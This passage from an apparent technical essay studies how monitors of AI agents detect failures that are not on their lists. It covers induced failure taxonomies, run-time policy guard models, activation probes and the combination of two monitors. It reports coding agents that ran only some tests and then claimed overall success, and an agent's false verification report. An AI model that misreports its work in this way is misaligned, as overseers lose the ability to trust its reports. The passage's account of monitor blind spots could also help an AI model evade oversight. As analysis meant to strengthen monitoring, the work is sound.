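The clustering also reintroduces force-fitting. K-means assigns every description to a group, so a strange failure that occurred only once gets the name of a common one. Someone looking for novel failures can read the descriptions farthest from any cluster center.

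In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of the mistakes chatbots make in conversations with several turns. They drafted categories from earlier research, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether these covered the mistakes in sample conversations and propose new types where they didn't. The researchers reviewed every proposal and merged or dropped those that overlapped with existing types, which left seven types. This takes more human time than clustering, but people have to review only the proposed types, not every trace.

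How well an open slot works also depends on the model that fills it. Tang and colleagues found that weaker judges tended to assign flaws to a single category, whatever the flaws were. A judge like that might put every flaw in the open slot or never use it.

A developer could easily test the slot by deleting one mode from the list and checking whether the judge describes that failure in its own words. The test should include clean traces, because GPT-4.1 proposed a new failure in 40% of the traces it read. If each proposal raised an alert, people would have to review two in five traces. But if proposals didn't affect the verdict, the monitor could describe an unlisted failure and still pass the trace. ProGuard's developers avoided this by rewarding the model for answering "unsafe" even when no category fitted.

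### A list built from the system's own traces

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on MAST, automated the construction of taxonomies. Their paper, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, presents AdaMAST, in which language models build a list of failures for one particular agent system.

1. **Analysis:** Models read a sample of the system's traces and describe its domain, the agents' roles and recurring behavior, such as loops and tool errors.
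2. **Curation:** They propose failure codes (named failures with definitions) for the system as a whole, for particular roles and for the domain.
3. **Consolidation:** They merge duplicates and discard codes that no trace supports.
4. **Agreement:** Four models separately look for errors in five new traces, and only then assign codes to what they found. The taxonomy passes if their kappa reaches 0.75 and its coverage reaches 70%. Otherwise, the models add, merge or relabel codes and try again, for up to five rounds.

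In the last step, the models look for errors before assigning codes, so they can find failures that the draft omits. However, if coverage means the share of those errors that fit some code, a taxonomy can pass even if 30% of them fit none.

Developers can repeat the revision as their system changes. Of 32 lists, 21 became shorter after their first revision and only two became longer. Revision can replace old codes with new ones, but it seems mostly to tidy the list.

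Lists for different domains have little in common. Across six domains, the average Jaccard overlap (the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across the two lists) was 0.14, about the same as for two lists of 20 codes with five in common. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues conclude that no list written in advance could contain all the failures specific to a role or domain.

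A general list could still catch these failures. When the researchers compared only broad families of failure, such as looping and format violations, the overlap rose to 0.50. One induced list has a code for breaking a physical law, which a monitor could also flag under a general heading such as "reasoning error". On TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces, the induced list was finer than a 20-category list that people had written, but 28 of its 29 codes had a clear counterpart in that list.

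Four software engineers labelled the TRAIL traces using the handmade list. Surprisingly, four language models agreed with them better when using the induced list (a kappa of 0.682) than when using the handmade one (0.516). But these scores cover only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), and a label counted if any one of the four models gave it. When two models had to agree, the kappa for the induced list fell to 0.500. For individual categories, even a more careful procedure reached only about 0.34.

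AdaMAST's developers also gave the lists to coding agents, which paused at set points to check their recent work for the listed failures. The table shows how many software problems the agents solved.

| Feedback | SWE-agent with GPT-5, 50 tasks | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, 150 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | Not tested |
| Fixed MAST list | 68% | 67.3% |
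| Induced list | 70% | 70.7% |

For SWE-agent, the induced list beat MAST by one task in a single run. Having a list seems to matter more than which list it is, since MAST beat free-text reflection by four tasks, though that difference is also small.

These figures measure whether agents succeed, not whether a monitor detects unlisted failures. An agent may solve more problems because the list reminds it to run the tests, and still report its work falsely. In one round of the Claude Code experiment, a separate judge read the finished sessions and looked for failures on the induced list. The most common was running only some of the tests and reporting overall success, which closely resembles the migration agent's false report. The judge found it in 21 of 50 sessions with no list, 17 with MAST and 23 with the induced list. The agents with the induced list solved the most problems but committed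 this failure at least as often as the others, even though it was on their list.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether a model should have to go through its failure taxonomy. Two Qwen models predicted whether an agent's attempt at a graduate-level math problem had succeeded. Putting the taxonomy in the prompt made little difference. With a taxonomy built from 20 runs, the smaller model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 92.5%, compared with 90% without a taxonomy, and the larger model's was about 86%, compared with 85%.

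When the models had to check each run against every code before deciding, balanced accuracy fell by 13 to 24 points. They found real flaws in the intermediate steps and predicted failure even for runs that succeeded. Their AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.92, so a different threshold would probably recover much of the loss.

This is unusually direct evidence about forcing a model's reasoning to follow a list. The harm was false alarms rather than blindness, but the codes came from the same system's traces, so the experiment didn't test unlisted failures. It does suggest a monitor shouldn't raise an alert whenever a code matches. On 17 terminal tasks with mixed results, successful runs matched a median of three codes and failed runs matched four.

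Building a list typically takes at least 17 model calls, plus the agreement rounds, and using it at an agent's checkpoints adds no calls. A more serious limitation is that the list can contain only what the models identified or looked for in the traces. If the sample contains no false reports from the migration agent, or the models accepted those it contains as true, the induced list will omit false reports too.

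### Rules supplied at run time

Some guard models, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a policy that the operator supplies with each case. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar model, from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, that handles text and images. In its slow mode, the model marks each rule as "hit", "not hit" or "not applicable", cites evidence, and then gives a verdict.

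If no rule matches, the model answers "safe". This reasoning could blind a monitor to unlisted failures, and the developers chose it deliberately. *SingGuard* states that "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe".

The training reinforces this behavior. The developers showed the model the same content under different policies and recomputed the label each time, so narrowing a rule or adding an exception could change the label from unsafe to safe. As with Augmented Policy Training, the model learns to apply whatever list it receives. In tests with changed rules, its accuracy was only 74% even with the relevant rule in its prompt, though a general-purpose model of similar size scored 65%.

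This lets a developer fix a gap quickly. Once someone discovers the false database report, the developer can add a rule against claiming to have run a check that doesn't appear in the log, without collecting examples or retraining the monitor. It can then rerun the monitor on stored transcripts to find earlier false reports. But none of this helps until someone notices the failure.

Checking every rule takes time, so SingGuard also has a hybrid mode that answers immediately if the model is confident and goes through the rules only if it isn't. This could weaken the main advantage of run-time policies. A new rule will often forbid something the model learned to classify as harmless, and the model might confidently answer "safe" without checking the rule.

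SingGuard reports a related problem in the slow mode, where the reasoning tended to justify the model's first verdict. It excludes the first token from the reinforcement-learning update so that training would reward the model for correcting a bad first answer.

### A second reader without the list

A developer can also keep the first monitor unchanged and add another that has no list. The second monitor might write a free-form description of each transcript, so people can look for patterns nobody had asked about. Anthropic has used hierarchical summarization in this way to monitor computer use. A model summarizes individual interactions, then summarizes the summaries, which can reveal harms visible only across many interactions.

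However, a summary can easily hide the migration agent's failure. "The agent moved the customer records and verified them" is a natural summary of the transcript, and it repeats the agent's false claim. The instructions should at least require separate lists of what the agent did and what it said it did. Summaries of summaries could also drop a failure that occurred only once, much as clustering does.

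A second monitor can be a probe, which doesn't read text. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared probes with text-reading monitors on nine tasks. In one, the monitor reads part of a model's chain of thought and predicts whether the model is about to stop reasoning. In another, a user keeps telling Gemma 3 27B that its answers are wrong, and the monitor predicts whether Gemma will use a command that supposedly deletes the model.

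Text-reading monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best text-reading monitor. On the task about when reasoning stops, every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90, even when trained on data from other subjects. Monitors based on GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, and one answered "yes" every time.

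This doesn't show that reading the chain of thought usually fails. The researchers chose tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did badly, and newer models may do better. Most of the tasks also aren't about misconduct.

It also doesn't show that probes find unlisted failures. The probes were trained on labelled examples of each task, while the text-reading monitors got a description and at most a handful of examples. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, so in effect it has a list with one entry. Probes take little compute, but a company that rents a model usually can't see the activations that probes read.

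The results for combined methods are more encouraging. An ensemble of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the researchers compared them. No single method was best on every task, which suggests that different methods make different mistakes.

### Joining two monitors with "or"

Suppose monitor A reasons through a taxonomy and monitor B reasons without one. The company flags a transcript if either monitor does. The table shows invented rates for each monitor and the pair.

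| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Pair, independent errors | Pair, maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed failures caught | 90% | 60% | 96% | 90% |
| Unlisted failures caught | 30% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 2% | 3% | 4.9% | 3% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the pair misses 10% × 40% = 4% of listed failures and 70% × 50% = 35% of unlisted ones, because it misses a failure only when both monitors do. It passes a harmless transcript only if both monitors pass it, so under the same assumption its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%.

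In this example, Monitor B catches more unlisted failures than Monitor A would at the same false-alarm rate. Monitor A could match Monitor B's 4.9% rate by flagging a random 3% of the transcripts it would otherwise pass, but it would then catch only 32% of unlisted failures.

A second monitor adds less when its errors correlate with the first's. Suppose monitor A catches 30 of 100 unlisted failures and monitor B catches 50. If their errors are independent, B catches half of the 70 that A misses, and the pair catches 65. If B catches 25 of the 30 that A catches and 25 of the 70 that A misses, the pair catches only 55. If B catches all 30 of A's and 20 others, the pair catches 50, no more than B alone. False alarms can overlap too, which would reduce the pair's total number of false alarms.

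Two monitors are likely to miss the same failures if they use the same model, learned from the same data, or lack the same evidence. Running one monitor repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding a second, because a single monitor tends to miss the same cases each time, as Park's judge did with omissions.

The TRAIL experiment offers some evidence that mixing models helps. Under an "or" rule, which counts a label if any one of four models gives it, a panel with models from three companies had a kappa of 0.682 with the experts, compared with 0.625 for four copies of GPT-5.4. When three of the four had to agree, the mixed panel fell to 0.307 and the copies only to 0.563. We would expect this if copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But the models also differ in ability, and the uncertainty ranges for 0.682 and 0.625 overlap.

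When failures are rare, the pair can raise many extra false alarms for each extra failure it catches. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 90 listed failures and 10 unlisted ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the pair catches about 93 failures, compared with 84 for monitor A alone, but false alarms rise from 198 to 489. That is about 33 extra false alarms for each extra failure caught.

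A company might reduce this burden by having another model check monitor B's alerts before a person sees them. If that model uses the original taxonomy, it may dismiss the failures monitor B is meant to catch, because they match nothing on the list. It should instead check the specific problem described in each alert against the evidence. For the false database report, it would search the log for the verification the agent claimed to have run.
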